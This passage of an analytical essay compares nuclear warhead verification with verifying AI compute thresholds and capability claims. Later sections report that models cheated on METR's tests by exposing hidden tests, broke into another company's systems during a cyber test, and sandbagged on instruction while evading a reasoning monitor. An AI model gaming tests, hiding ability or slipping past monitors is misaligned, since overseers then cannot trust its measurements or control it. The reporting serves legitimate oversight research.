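Kowitt and colleagues based their main result on measurements from 2 and 4 September. The enriched foil had an average ratio of 0.372, six standard deviations below the ratio for depleted uranium. The three measurements of the foil on those days also agreed with one another.

They left out the data from 3 September because the generator's output was unstable, which they noticed when the ratios did not match what they expected. Excluding data after seeing unexpected results can bias a result, but it made little difference here. Averaging all seven uncorrected measurements still gives a gap of more than six standard deviations.

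The instability matters more for a real inspection because the circuit measures the two windows one after the other, so a change in the generator's output between them can look like a change in the item. In the data from 3 September alone, the gap was only about three standard deviations. The group corrected that day's data with a digital recorder and proposed an analog circuit that measures both windows at once.

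Highly enriched and depleted uranium are also close to opposite extremes of enrichment. A fake with an isotope ratio halfway between them would have differed from the genuine item by about three standard deviations, and reaching six would have taken roughly four times as much counting. The group had no plutonium to test and did not try a fake with a different shape.

#### Imitating a resonance

With only two windows, a host might be able to imitate uranium-235 with another element. Engel and Danagoulian list resonances of indium and iridium at about 9.07 electronvolts. Judging by Kowitt and colleagues' arrival times for uranium, neutrons of that energy would arrive at about 55 microseconds, inside the first window. The right thickness of indium might therefore produce a similar ratio, if it did not absorb too many neutrons in the second window. A full spectrum would expose the substitution,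 because indium has other strong resonances that uranium-235 lacks. Kowitt and colleagues did not test this kind of fake.

They describe a stronger test that measures the shape of one resonance through several narrow windows. They tried it on a tungsten plate, and the counts agreed with a digital spectrum. But each extra window adds measuring time and reveals more of the spectrum to the inspector.

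#### Seeing past the filter

The filter protects the item only if the inspector never measures a known object behind it. In the uranium test, dividing 0.372 by 0.482 cancels most of the filter's effect and gives 0.77. An inspector who knew what the depleted plate contained could then infer that the enriched foil let through roughly 23 percent fewer neutrons at the resonance than the plate. The host would therefore have to forbid measuring known objects, or an empty container, behind the secret filter. That would also stop the inspector from testing whether the system rejects a known fake.

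### Are the windows attributes?

Kowitt and colleagues expect the parties to agree on the windows, the measuring time and the statistical test during treaty negotiations. They do not discuss whether the windows are themselves attributes, but it seems fair to infer that they partly are. Anyone who reads the treaty can tell from a window at 8.8 electronvolts that uranium-235 is of interest. This reveals little about a warhead component that everyone expects to contain uranium-235, but a window for a less obvious isotope could reveal a secret material.

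The second window could be sensitive too. Kowitt and colleagues note that a realistic item might need a different window. If the host asked to move the window, the inspector could suspect that something in the item absorbs neutrons at the original energies, and could look up which isotopes do. The host might therefore reveal something before any measurement, as with mass thresholds. Agreeing on one list of windows for all types of item would reduce this risk, but some of those windows might suit a particular item badly.

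Unlike a mass threshold, a window does not specify how much of the isotope an item should contain. The expected ratio comes from the reference item, and the filter hides what that ratio means. But the parties can agree on a window only if the host will acknowledge an interest in the isotope, which is much the same as Johnson's requirement that an attribute be negotiable.

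## Claims that AI training compute is above or below a threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A developer that declares "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" is describing what its computers did over several months. The host is the developer, or the state that answers for it, and the inspector has to judge a claim about the past, whereas a warhead inspector can use an instrument to measure an object in a container. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, but nobody can tell from the file alone how many operations went into it.

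### Counting operations, and why developers hide the total

There are two common ways to calculate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds

For example, 30,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, do about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The second method starts from the model, and is a rule of thumb for language models:

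training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 35 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from, takes about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations.

These formulas also suggest why a developer might hide the total. A rival who knows it can work out how much text the developer used, given the number of weights, or how efficiently the chips ran, given the number of chips and the length of the run. Comparing the total with the model's performance also gives an idea of how good the developer's methods are. This explanation is an inference, but it fits *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which lists weights, algorithms and data as the sensitive information that inspections must protect. The paper adds that states have historically worried more about leaks that threaten their security than about trade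 secrets.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate. A table in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and gives no figure for the French company Mistral, which did not disclose its training details. Even well-informed outsiders disagree about whether any model exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that none does and that current models are several orders of magnitude below that number. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that a handful already do. Brookings was probably wrong about the distance, since 10²⁶ is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

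### The thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Law | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidelines | 10²³ | a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks |
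| California | 10²⁶ | developers must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | similar duties, and the state publishes a list of large developers |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ | similar duties, with yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical wording (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A developer is "large" if its yearly revenue is above $500 million. Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws.

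The best-explained threshold is 10²³ FLOP, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as the compute typically used to train a model with one billion weights on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, such a model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which is a large dataset. But the Commission first proposed 10²², as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows, so even this threshold depended on judgement.

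The 10²⁵ threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model does not match them. California's legislature wanted to cover frontier models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the law includes no calculation to support its 10²⁶ threshold. The states most likely took that number from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the number arbitrary.

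None of these numbers caps training compute, but a treaty might. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. "Above 10²⁶" is a lower-bound claim, like "more than 500 grams of plutonium". A developer under a treaty cap would have to prove an upper-bound claim, such as "below 10²⁶".

Domestic regulators can often avoid the secrecy problem by demanding the documents. The EU's AI Office can ask for technical documentation that includes the computing resources used. Illinois will let auditors read unredacted material, though the developer can require them to read it on site without taking notes. States would be much less willing to show such material to a rival government. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists likely similarities between AI and nuclear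 treaties, including the need to protect sensitive information, well-resourced adversaries, and the need to check nationwide inventories of items with civilian uses. Baker expects states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they give AI security a low priority.

### Recomputing part of a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made the first detailed proposal. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chips' memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove to inspectors how it had trained the model in each snapshot. Inspectors would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large training run.

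Proving how a snapshot arose usually means repeating some of the work. Training is a long series of steps, each of which changes the weights slightly, and the same step repeated from the same starting point should give nearly the same result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out a procedure for companies that adapt a model privately:

1. During training, the company records a hash of the weights at regular intervals. It also records hashes of the optimizer state (running values that guide each update) and of the data that passes between groups of the model's layers.
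2. An auditor chooses one group of layers and one block of steps. A trusted enclave, a protected part of a processor that even its owner should be unable to look into or alter, loads the saved data and checks it against the hashes.
3. The enclave repeats the calculation and measures how far its output is from the recorded output, as a fraction of the recorded output.
4. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, τ, the result is "fail". Otherwise the enclave goes on to check the backward calculation and the update to the weights.

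The enclave works as an information barrier because it handles secret weights and releases only "pass" or "fail". It needs a tolerance because different chips round numbers differently. A dishonest company could hide a small change within the tolerance at every step, and the changes might add up. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design for training with privacy guarantees that keeps a running total of the differences and withholds its certificate if that total exceeds a limit.

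Checking a random sample of the recorded steps takes much less work than checking them all, and it protects well against a host that falsifies many steps. If 1 percent of the steps are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But a host might need to falsify only one step to hide compute. It could train for a month off the record and then log the resulting large change in the weights as a single step. A random sample of 300 from a million steps would include that step only 0.03 percent of the time, so an inspector should also check the steps where the weights changed most. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* has the more modest aim of catching repeated deviations rather than every one.

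A check on training compute can also miss the compute used before its starting point. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method for checking an outside company hired to refine an existing model. The model's owner publishes the starting weights, data and training rules, and a committee replays parts of the work from evidence that the company has committed to. The method doesn't cover the training that produced the starting weights, which might account for nearly all the compute. It also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state.

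A more complete record would cover a model's whole history. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic chain of records that the developer can add to but not rewrite. The chain is meant to give an inspector confidence that a declared stream of data produced the model, with no undeclared updates. The inspector can then ask whether a particular piece of data was used in training. In principle, the chain could also record the number of operations in each step, and the developer could give a zero-knowledge proof that the total was below a cap.

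Such a proof would show only that the recorded numbers add up correctly. The inspector would need another reason to believe the numbers themselves, as with the Warhead Passports that Perry and Zhukov proposed. A cryptographic proof of every training operation would remove much of this doubt, but producing it would take far more computing than the training itself.

### Looking for compute that is missing from the records

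An inspector can confirm that a model's training compute is above a threshold by verifying enough of the training. If the inspector confirms 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the model's history, the total is above 10²⁶ whatever else the developer did. To confirm that the total is below a threshold, the inspector also has to rule out further training elsewhere, which is impossible from records of the declared run alone, even if they are perfect.

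Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the declared training, and that those models have the properties the rules require. They must also account for the use of known data centres and look for hidden ones. A host that cheats will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they would catch a false log 90 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, the host would build a hidden data centre, and the better check on logs would not help catch it.

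A chip count can give a rough upper limit on training compute. Running at full speed for 100 days, the 30,000 chips in the earlier example could do 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who had counted the chips could therefore accept a claim of "below 3 × 10²⁶" without seeing any training records. A claim of "below 10²⁶" is much harder to verify, because the total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁶ if the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed and 1.2 × 10²⁶ if they ran at 45 percent. Power meters could narrow this range, but Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best possible efficiency as an unsolved problem.

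They describe six largely independent layers of verification, which the table combines with the recomputing methods from 2026.

| Method | What it could contribute | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | trustworthy logs of what each chip ran | some versions are common, but not secure enough to satisfy rival states |
| Taps on the network between chips | a comparison of the data traffic with the declared run | proposed; some versions could be added to existing chips |
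| Power meters and similar sensors | an estimate of a data centre's total compute | proposed; probably needs a separate trusted cluster for analysis |
| Recomputing recorded steps | evidence that the declared training took place | published protocols, made for purposes other than counting compute |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | reports of hidden or misdescribed runs | precedents exist, but their effectiveness is unclear |
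| National intelligence | evidence of hidden data centres or false declarations | precedents exist, but other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified. But they expect that hosts could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also warns that running training inside protected hardware can add substantial overhead. Checking samples in an enclave is therefore more realistic than running the whole training there.

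### One bit between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷

As with plutonium, the threshold determines how much a perfectly reliable answer reveals. In this invented example, outsiders estimate that a model's training took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. They spread probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, so 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ is as likely as 4 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶. Leakage is measured as log₂(1 ÷ p), as it is for plutonium mass.

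| True claim | Probability beforehand | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| above 10²⁵ | 100% | 0 |
| above 2 × 10²⁶ | 70% | 0.5 |
| above 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 1 |
| above 8 × 10²⁶ | 10% | 3.4 |
| below 8 × 10²⁶ | 90% | 0.15 |
| below 10²⁷ | 100% | 0 |

3.2 × 10²⁶ is 10 to the power 26.5, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. The result depends on the scale as well as the range. If outsiders had thought every number of operations between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ equally likely, they would have given "above 3.2 × 10²⁶" a 76 percent chance of being true, and learning that it was true would have given them only 0.4 bits of information.

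New York's list will publicly show which companies have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶. Listing a company reveals nothing new if everyone already believes this about it. If outsiders think a company's best model is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, and equally likely to be above or below 10²⁶, listing the company reveals one bit, although the list does not identify the model. If a company earns more than $500 million and offers its models in New York but is not listed, either all its models are below 10²⁶ or it is breaking the law.

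### Why a cap is harder than a floor

A low minimum, such as the 500 grams used at Los Alamos, does not change how the host builds its pits, because nobody designs a pit to contain as little plutonium as an inspector will accept.

More compute generally makes a better model, so a developer that wants to compete has a reason to use nearly all the training compute a cap allows. The cap itself can therefore reveal roughly how much the developer used. In the example above, the claim "below 10²⁷" reveals nothing on its own. But if outsiders are sure that the developer used at least 80 percent of its allowance, they can place the model's training compute between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, which gives them 3.4 bits of information before any inspection.

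This leak may do little damage. A pit's mass is a clue to its design, but a compute total that a treaty has pushed towards its cap reveals little about how a developer trains. A rival would care more about the developer's efficiency, which the answer "below 10²⁷" does not directly reveal.

The larger problem is measurement error. Suppose inspectors can measure training compute with a typical random error of 5 × 10²⁵, which is 5 percent of a 10²⁷ cap. An honest developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁶ would appear to exceed the cap 16 percent of the time, and a developer that used 1.05 × 10²⁷ would appear to comply equally often. To reduce its risk of appearing to exceed the cap to about 2 percent, the honest developer would have to stop at 9 × 10²⁶ and give up a tenth of its allowance. Inspectors could instead report a violation only when they measured more than 1.1 × 10²⁷, but developers would soon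 learn that they could use more than the treaty allowed.

Plutonium inspectors can avoid this choice by setting the threshold far below the real masses. With a compute cap, any margin for error either burdens the developer or weakens the treaty. Baker and colleagues also note that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise, so these methods may miss training runs just above a cap.

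### What counts as training

Developers can also stay below a threshold by shifting work to computation that its definition doesn't count. The three state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. They count both integer and floating-point operations, so switching to integer arithmetic would not exclude any work. The European Commission's *Article 51* refers only to floating-point operations, so a literal reading might exclude integer arithmetic.

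Distillation is a more important gap. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. New York's original bill covered such models if the larger one was a frontier model and the smaller one cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law dropped this clause. A developer could now train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, distill it into a smaller one with 10²⁴, and release only the smaller one. The law would still cover the developer because of the first model, but the released model would not obviously count as a frontier model. None of the state definitions mentions the compute used to generate artificial training data.

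Other gaps appear when several companies work on the same model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose a model starts at 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold, and three companies in turn each add 30 percent of that amount. The total is then about 1.7 × 10²⁵, but none of the three modifications reaches a third. The Commission's FAQ does not explain who would have to notify the Commission in this case. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵, which applied when the original model was itself above the main threshold, according to the California State Assembly.

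Two reasonable counting rules can give different totals for the same training run, even when the count is honest. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. Counting the repeated work can raise the total from about 6 operations per weight and token to about 8. A run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations without the repeated work is 1.2 × 10²⁶ with it, and a meter attached to the hardware would record something closer to the higher figure. A treaty would have to specify which rule applies, just as the UK–Norway and Los Alamos teams had to specify which isotope they divided by which. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as one of the details that compute accounting has to resolve.

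### How thresholds age

AI thresholds go out of date quickly, whereas the published minimum for American pits can stay true for as long as the pits exist. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) placed 10²⁵ at the frontier and 10²⁶ above it. By July 2026, Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above 10²⁶ and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, "above 10²⁶" will soon stop identifying the most advanced models.

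A claim that training compute is above a fixed threshold reveals less over time. When GPT-4 was new, an outsider might have thought its training compute was equally likely to fall anywhere between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. The claim "above 10²⁵ FLOP" would have given that outsider one bit of information, but it reveals nothing about a model that everyone already places above 10²⁶ FLOP.

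An upper-bound claim, by contrast, can reveal more over time. "Below 10²⁷" reveals nothing about today's model in the example, but if outsiders place its successor between 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 3.2 × 10²⁷, the same claim about the successor reveals one bit. A host that agrees to a high cap because passing results reveal nothing may find, a few years later, that every passing result reveals information.

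A cap also restrains less as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), then after three years a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match one that needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses "effective compute", which adjusts the count for such improvements. This adjustment would keep a cap relevant for longer. But to apply it to a particular developer, inspectors would need to know how efficient the developer's methods are, which is one of the things the developer most wants to hide.

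Legislators can instead update the number. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the EU threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. One of its criteria is whether outsiders can verify who is covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that power.

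Each revision also reopens the negotiation, which could leak information just as talks about mass thresholds could. If a developer argued for 3 × 10²⁶ and against 2 × 10²⁶, rivals might guess that its next model's training compute would fall between the two. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting a schedule of increases, but the parties would have to predict the pace of AI development when they signed it.

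## Claims that an AI system has or lacks a capability

Laws use training compute as a proxy for capability. Developers also make direct claims about capability, and these already use thresholds. The developer defines a level in advance and later announces whether a model has reached it. "GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical" is a lower-bound claim, and "Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2" is an upper-bound claim. In both cases the developer is the host, but it also chooses the threshold and announces the result, both of which would need the inspector's agreement in a warhead inspection.

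### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Critical is its highest level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- With no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
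- Given only a general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

In that post, published on 7 August before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The tests had not yet established the lower-bound claim, but Astra had done well enough that OpenAI would not make the upper-bound claim either. A display with one green and one red light cannot show this result. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold.

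The definition leaves a lot to judgement because OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no test for whether a system is well defended. In August the technology news site SiliconANGLE pointed out that the company had not specified which of the two conditions Astra might meet. The September announcement describes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which fits the first condition but doesn't settle whether the model meets the second.

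The main evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards released with the model on 3 September. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

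Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, since the targets differed and the two groups may define "hardened" differently, but a reader could not tell from the word "Critical" that the findings differed.

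OpenAI assigned the level itself. Its Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation on the safeguards, and its leadership decided they were good enough for release. The published card leaves out the names and configurations of the products Astra broke into, and how the exploits work. OpenAI also withholds parts of its internal safeguards report that might help attackers.

A model's capability level also does not determine whether OpenAI will release it. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later OpenAI released a Critical model, though Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. The December description may have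 been too simple, because the level measures what a model can do with the right tools and access, while the decision to release it also depends on its safeguards.

### CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic, another American developer, defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

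Anthropic reached the second conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept it below CB-2. This resembles template matching, with Mythos 5.1 as the reference item, and shares its weakness. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes similar reasoning for the previous Opus model. He accepts it, but objects that Anthropic's tests of autonomy no longer distinguish between its strongest models, so the company has to judge by impression.

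The definition of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of an earlier Anthropic system card, compares the two versions. The old one was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a leading specialist sounds harder than assisting a team, so a model might have met the old definition but not the new one. Anyone comparing "not CB-2" claims across models needs to know which definition applied to each.

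Anthropic, like OpenAI, makes the determination itself. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside groups, Frontier Design and METR, that tested the model before release. Some of the evidence about Anthropic's models stays private. The public version of the first risk report under Anthropic's current safety policy omits an appendix, and the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how much it redacts.

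Another of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical: a sustained doubling, due to AI, in the pace of the company's development. Anthropic writes that its internal measures do not show one. Rivals can use this statement as an upper limit on how much Anthropic gains from its own models, which is a commercial secret, unlike the information in "not CB-2".

### What the level gives away

Suppose that in July a rival developer put the chance that Astra would reach Critical at 20 percent, and that the August post raised this estimate to 70 percent (both figures are invented). By the measure used for plutonium mass, going from 20 percent to certainty takes log₂(1 ÷ 0.2) = 2.32 bits of information. The August post supplied 1.81 of those bits, and the September announcement supplied only the remaining 0.51. "Not CB-2" revealed even less, because most outsiders would have expected Opus 5.5 to get the same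 result as a similar model.

This information also has limited practical value. A rival learns that current methods can produce such a model, which may encourage it to try, but not how to do it. A criminal learns that Astra's weights are worth stealing and its safeguards worth attacking, but neither the criminal nor the rival learns of a flaw in any product.

A rival learns more from the evidence published with the capability level than from the level itself. The system card discloses that Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, along with web access and ordinary debugging tools, and how many hours it needed. OpenAI has protected the targets of the exploits more carefully than the method of finding the exploits, which is reasonable because anyone who learned where an unpatched flaw was could use it at once.

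### One model with three time horizons

A coarse level might be easier to trust if an inspector's equipment measured the ability in secret and showed the result only as a light. In June, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran into a difficulty relevant to this approach when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

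METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules. The last three columns below show whether each estimate exceeds an invented threshold.

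| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Over 10 hours | Over 24 hours | Over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | yes | no | no |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | yes | yes | no |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | yes | yes | yes |

With a threshold of 24 or 100 hours, the result depends on the scoring rule. With a threshold of 10 hours, it would also depend on the rule if the parties required the whole 95 percent interval to lie above 10 hours. The first rule would then give "no" and the second "yes". METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. The two larger ones are extrapolations, because the longest tasks take a person about a day.

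The dispute over how to count cheating is about what the test is for. METR normally counts it as failure because the model did not do the task. But someone worried about cyberattacks might see a model that breaks into the grading system as more dangerous. The parties could agree to count cheating against whoever makes the claim, so that it is a failure when the claim is that a model has an ability and a success when the claim is that it lacks one. This is cautious, but it can make the test useless. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is over 270 hours, so Sol would exceed almost any upper limit that METR's tasks could check.

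OpenAI faces the same problem with refusals. One of its biology tests has 60 questions, and the company treats a score of 80 percent as a sign of its High level. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63 percent. The score rises to 90 percent if each refusal counts as correct, on the assumption that the model might have known the answer. OpenAI reports both figures and uses the higher one.

Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. It would meet a 75 percent threshold for the share of scenarios solved at least once, but not for the average success rate. The share solved at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can try many times.

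METR still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A warhead inspector who sees only a light lacks this kind of additional evidence and could not make a similar judgement.

### Testing a model without seeing it

METR's evaluation of Sol was also confidential, protected by a contract instead of an information barrier. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version called "railfree", and METR signed a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that the staff did not make it change any conclusion, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the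 evaluation as formal oversight.

A contract of this kind depends on the two sides' goodwill and on courts that both accept, so it would not work well between rival states. A secure enclave, the protected processor already proposed for checking training, could take over part of the job:

1. The parties agree on the test program, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the threshold.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions.
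3. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program it is running. Each side checks this before releasing its decryption key.
4. The enclave runs the test, shows "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else.

In a capability evaluation, both the developer and the evaluator have secrets. A warhead inspector can let the host study the whole measurement, but a developer that saw the evaluator's questions could train its model to answer them or to avoid answering them.

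In an attested audit, the enclave also signs a certificate that ties the result to a hash of the weights, so a regulator could later check that the developer was still running the model that passed. Encrypted testing keeps the data encrypted even during computation. Alternatively, the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof that particular weights produced a particular score. Encrypted testing and zero-knowledge proofs both need far more computing than running the model.

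Testing a capability is harder than checking recorded training steps, as some enclave designs of 2026 are meant to do. A training step can be checked by repeating the calculation and seeing whether the result is close to the recorded one, but a capability test also needs good questions and a fair way to grade the answers.

#### Long tasks and dangerous ones

A list of multiple-choice questions would fit easily into an enclave, but the browser test would not, because it ran for 41 hours and needed source code, debuggers, a working copy of the browser and web access. Each of these adds software that both parties have to check, and secrets could leak through a web connection.

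A sealed test could also be unsafe. OpenAI acknowledges that agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Since then, OpenAI has monitored all work in which Astra uses tools, including the model's written reasoning, and staff can stop a run. An enclave that hid everything would shut out those staff. The parties could put an automatic monitor inside it, but they would have to trust the monitor to detect an escape.

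Reading the records of a test can also reveal faults in the test itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out working proteins from five candidates without knowing how many worked. The records showed that some early versions of Astra had worked out the number from a file setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason. If it had seen only a pass-or-fail result, it might have kept using the test.

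#### Doing badly on purpose

Unlike plutonium, a model can change its own measurement by deliberately scoring below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. If a treaty had set an upper limit of 75 percent, the model would have exceeded it without the instruction and passed with it.

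When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught the sandbagging on less than 11 percent of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because the testers told Astra to sandbag, these results are not evidence that it does so unprompted.

An enclave could prevent a developer from slipping in such an instruction, because the attestation would cover the prompt as well as the program. It would not reveal whether the developer had trained the model to do badly on certain subjects. Inspectors might recover hidden ability by training the model further inside the enclave, but a developer would be reluctant to allow that. Tests can also understate a model's ability when nobody cheats. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, since better prompts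 or tools might bring out more. One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write exploits, but even a hundred failures may only reflect poor prompting. As with training compute, an upper-bound claim is therefore much harder to verify than a lower-bound one.

### Abilities that are dangerous to name

A precise capability threshold can fail Johnson's test of negotiability, because naming the ability may itself reveal a secret. Anyone who read the threshold "can break into version 12 of this browser" would learn that version 12 has a security flaw. A precise biological threshold might have to name a pathogen and the step at which most attempts to make a weapon fail.

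OpenAI has written three detailed scenarios for biological attacks, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and uses them to test its safeguards. It shows them to a few trusted outsiders but does not publish them, because they might help an attacker. Instead, it gives the public terms such as "novice" and "known" threats.

Developers can avoid this problem by testing a harmless substitute. In one OpenAI test, a model must predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. In another, it answers questions about mutations in a well-studied human protein. The company can describe these tests openly and publish the thresholds. But it concedes that the tests are not directly relevant to a real threat, and that it had difficulty setting the thresholds, which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Such a test measures something related to the property that matters, as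 the search for oxide at Los Alamos did.

Old software flaws are another kind of substitute. The ExploitBench benchmark uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which are safe to discuss because the makers have fixed them. But Astra scored 100 percent, and OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used another that it had memorized. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Such a test needs constant renewal, because the oldest flaws are the safest to name but the least useful for testing.

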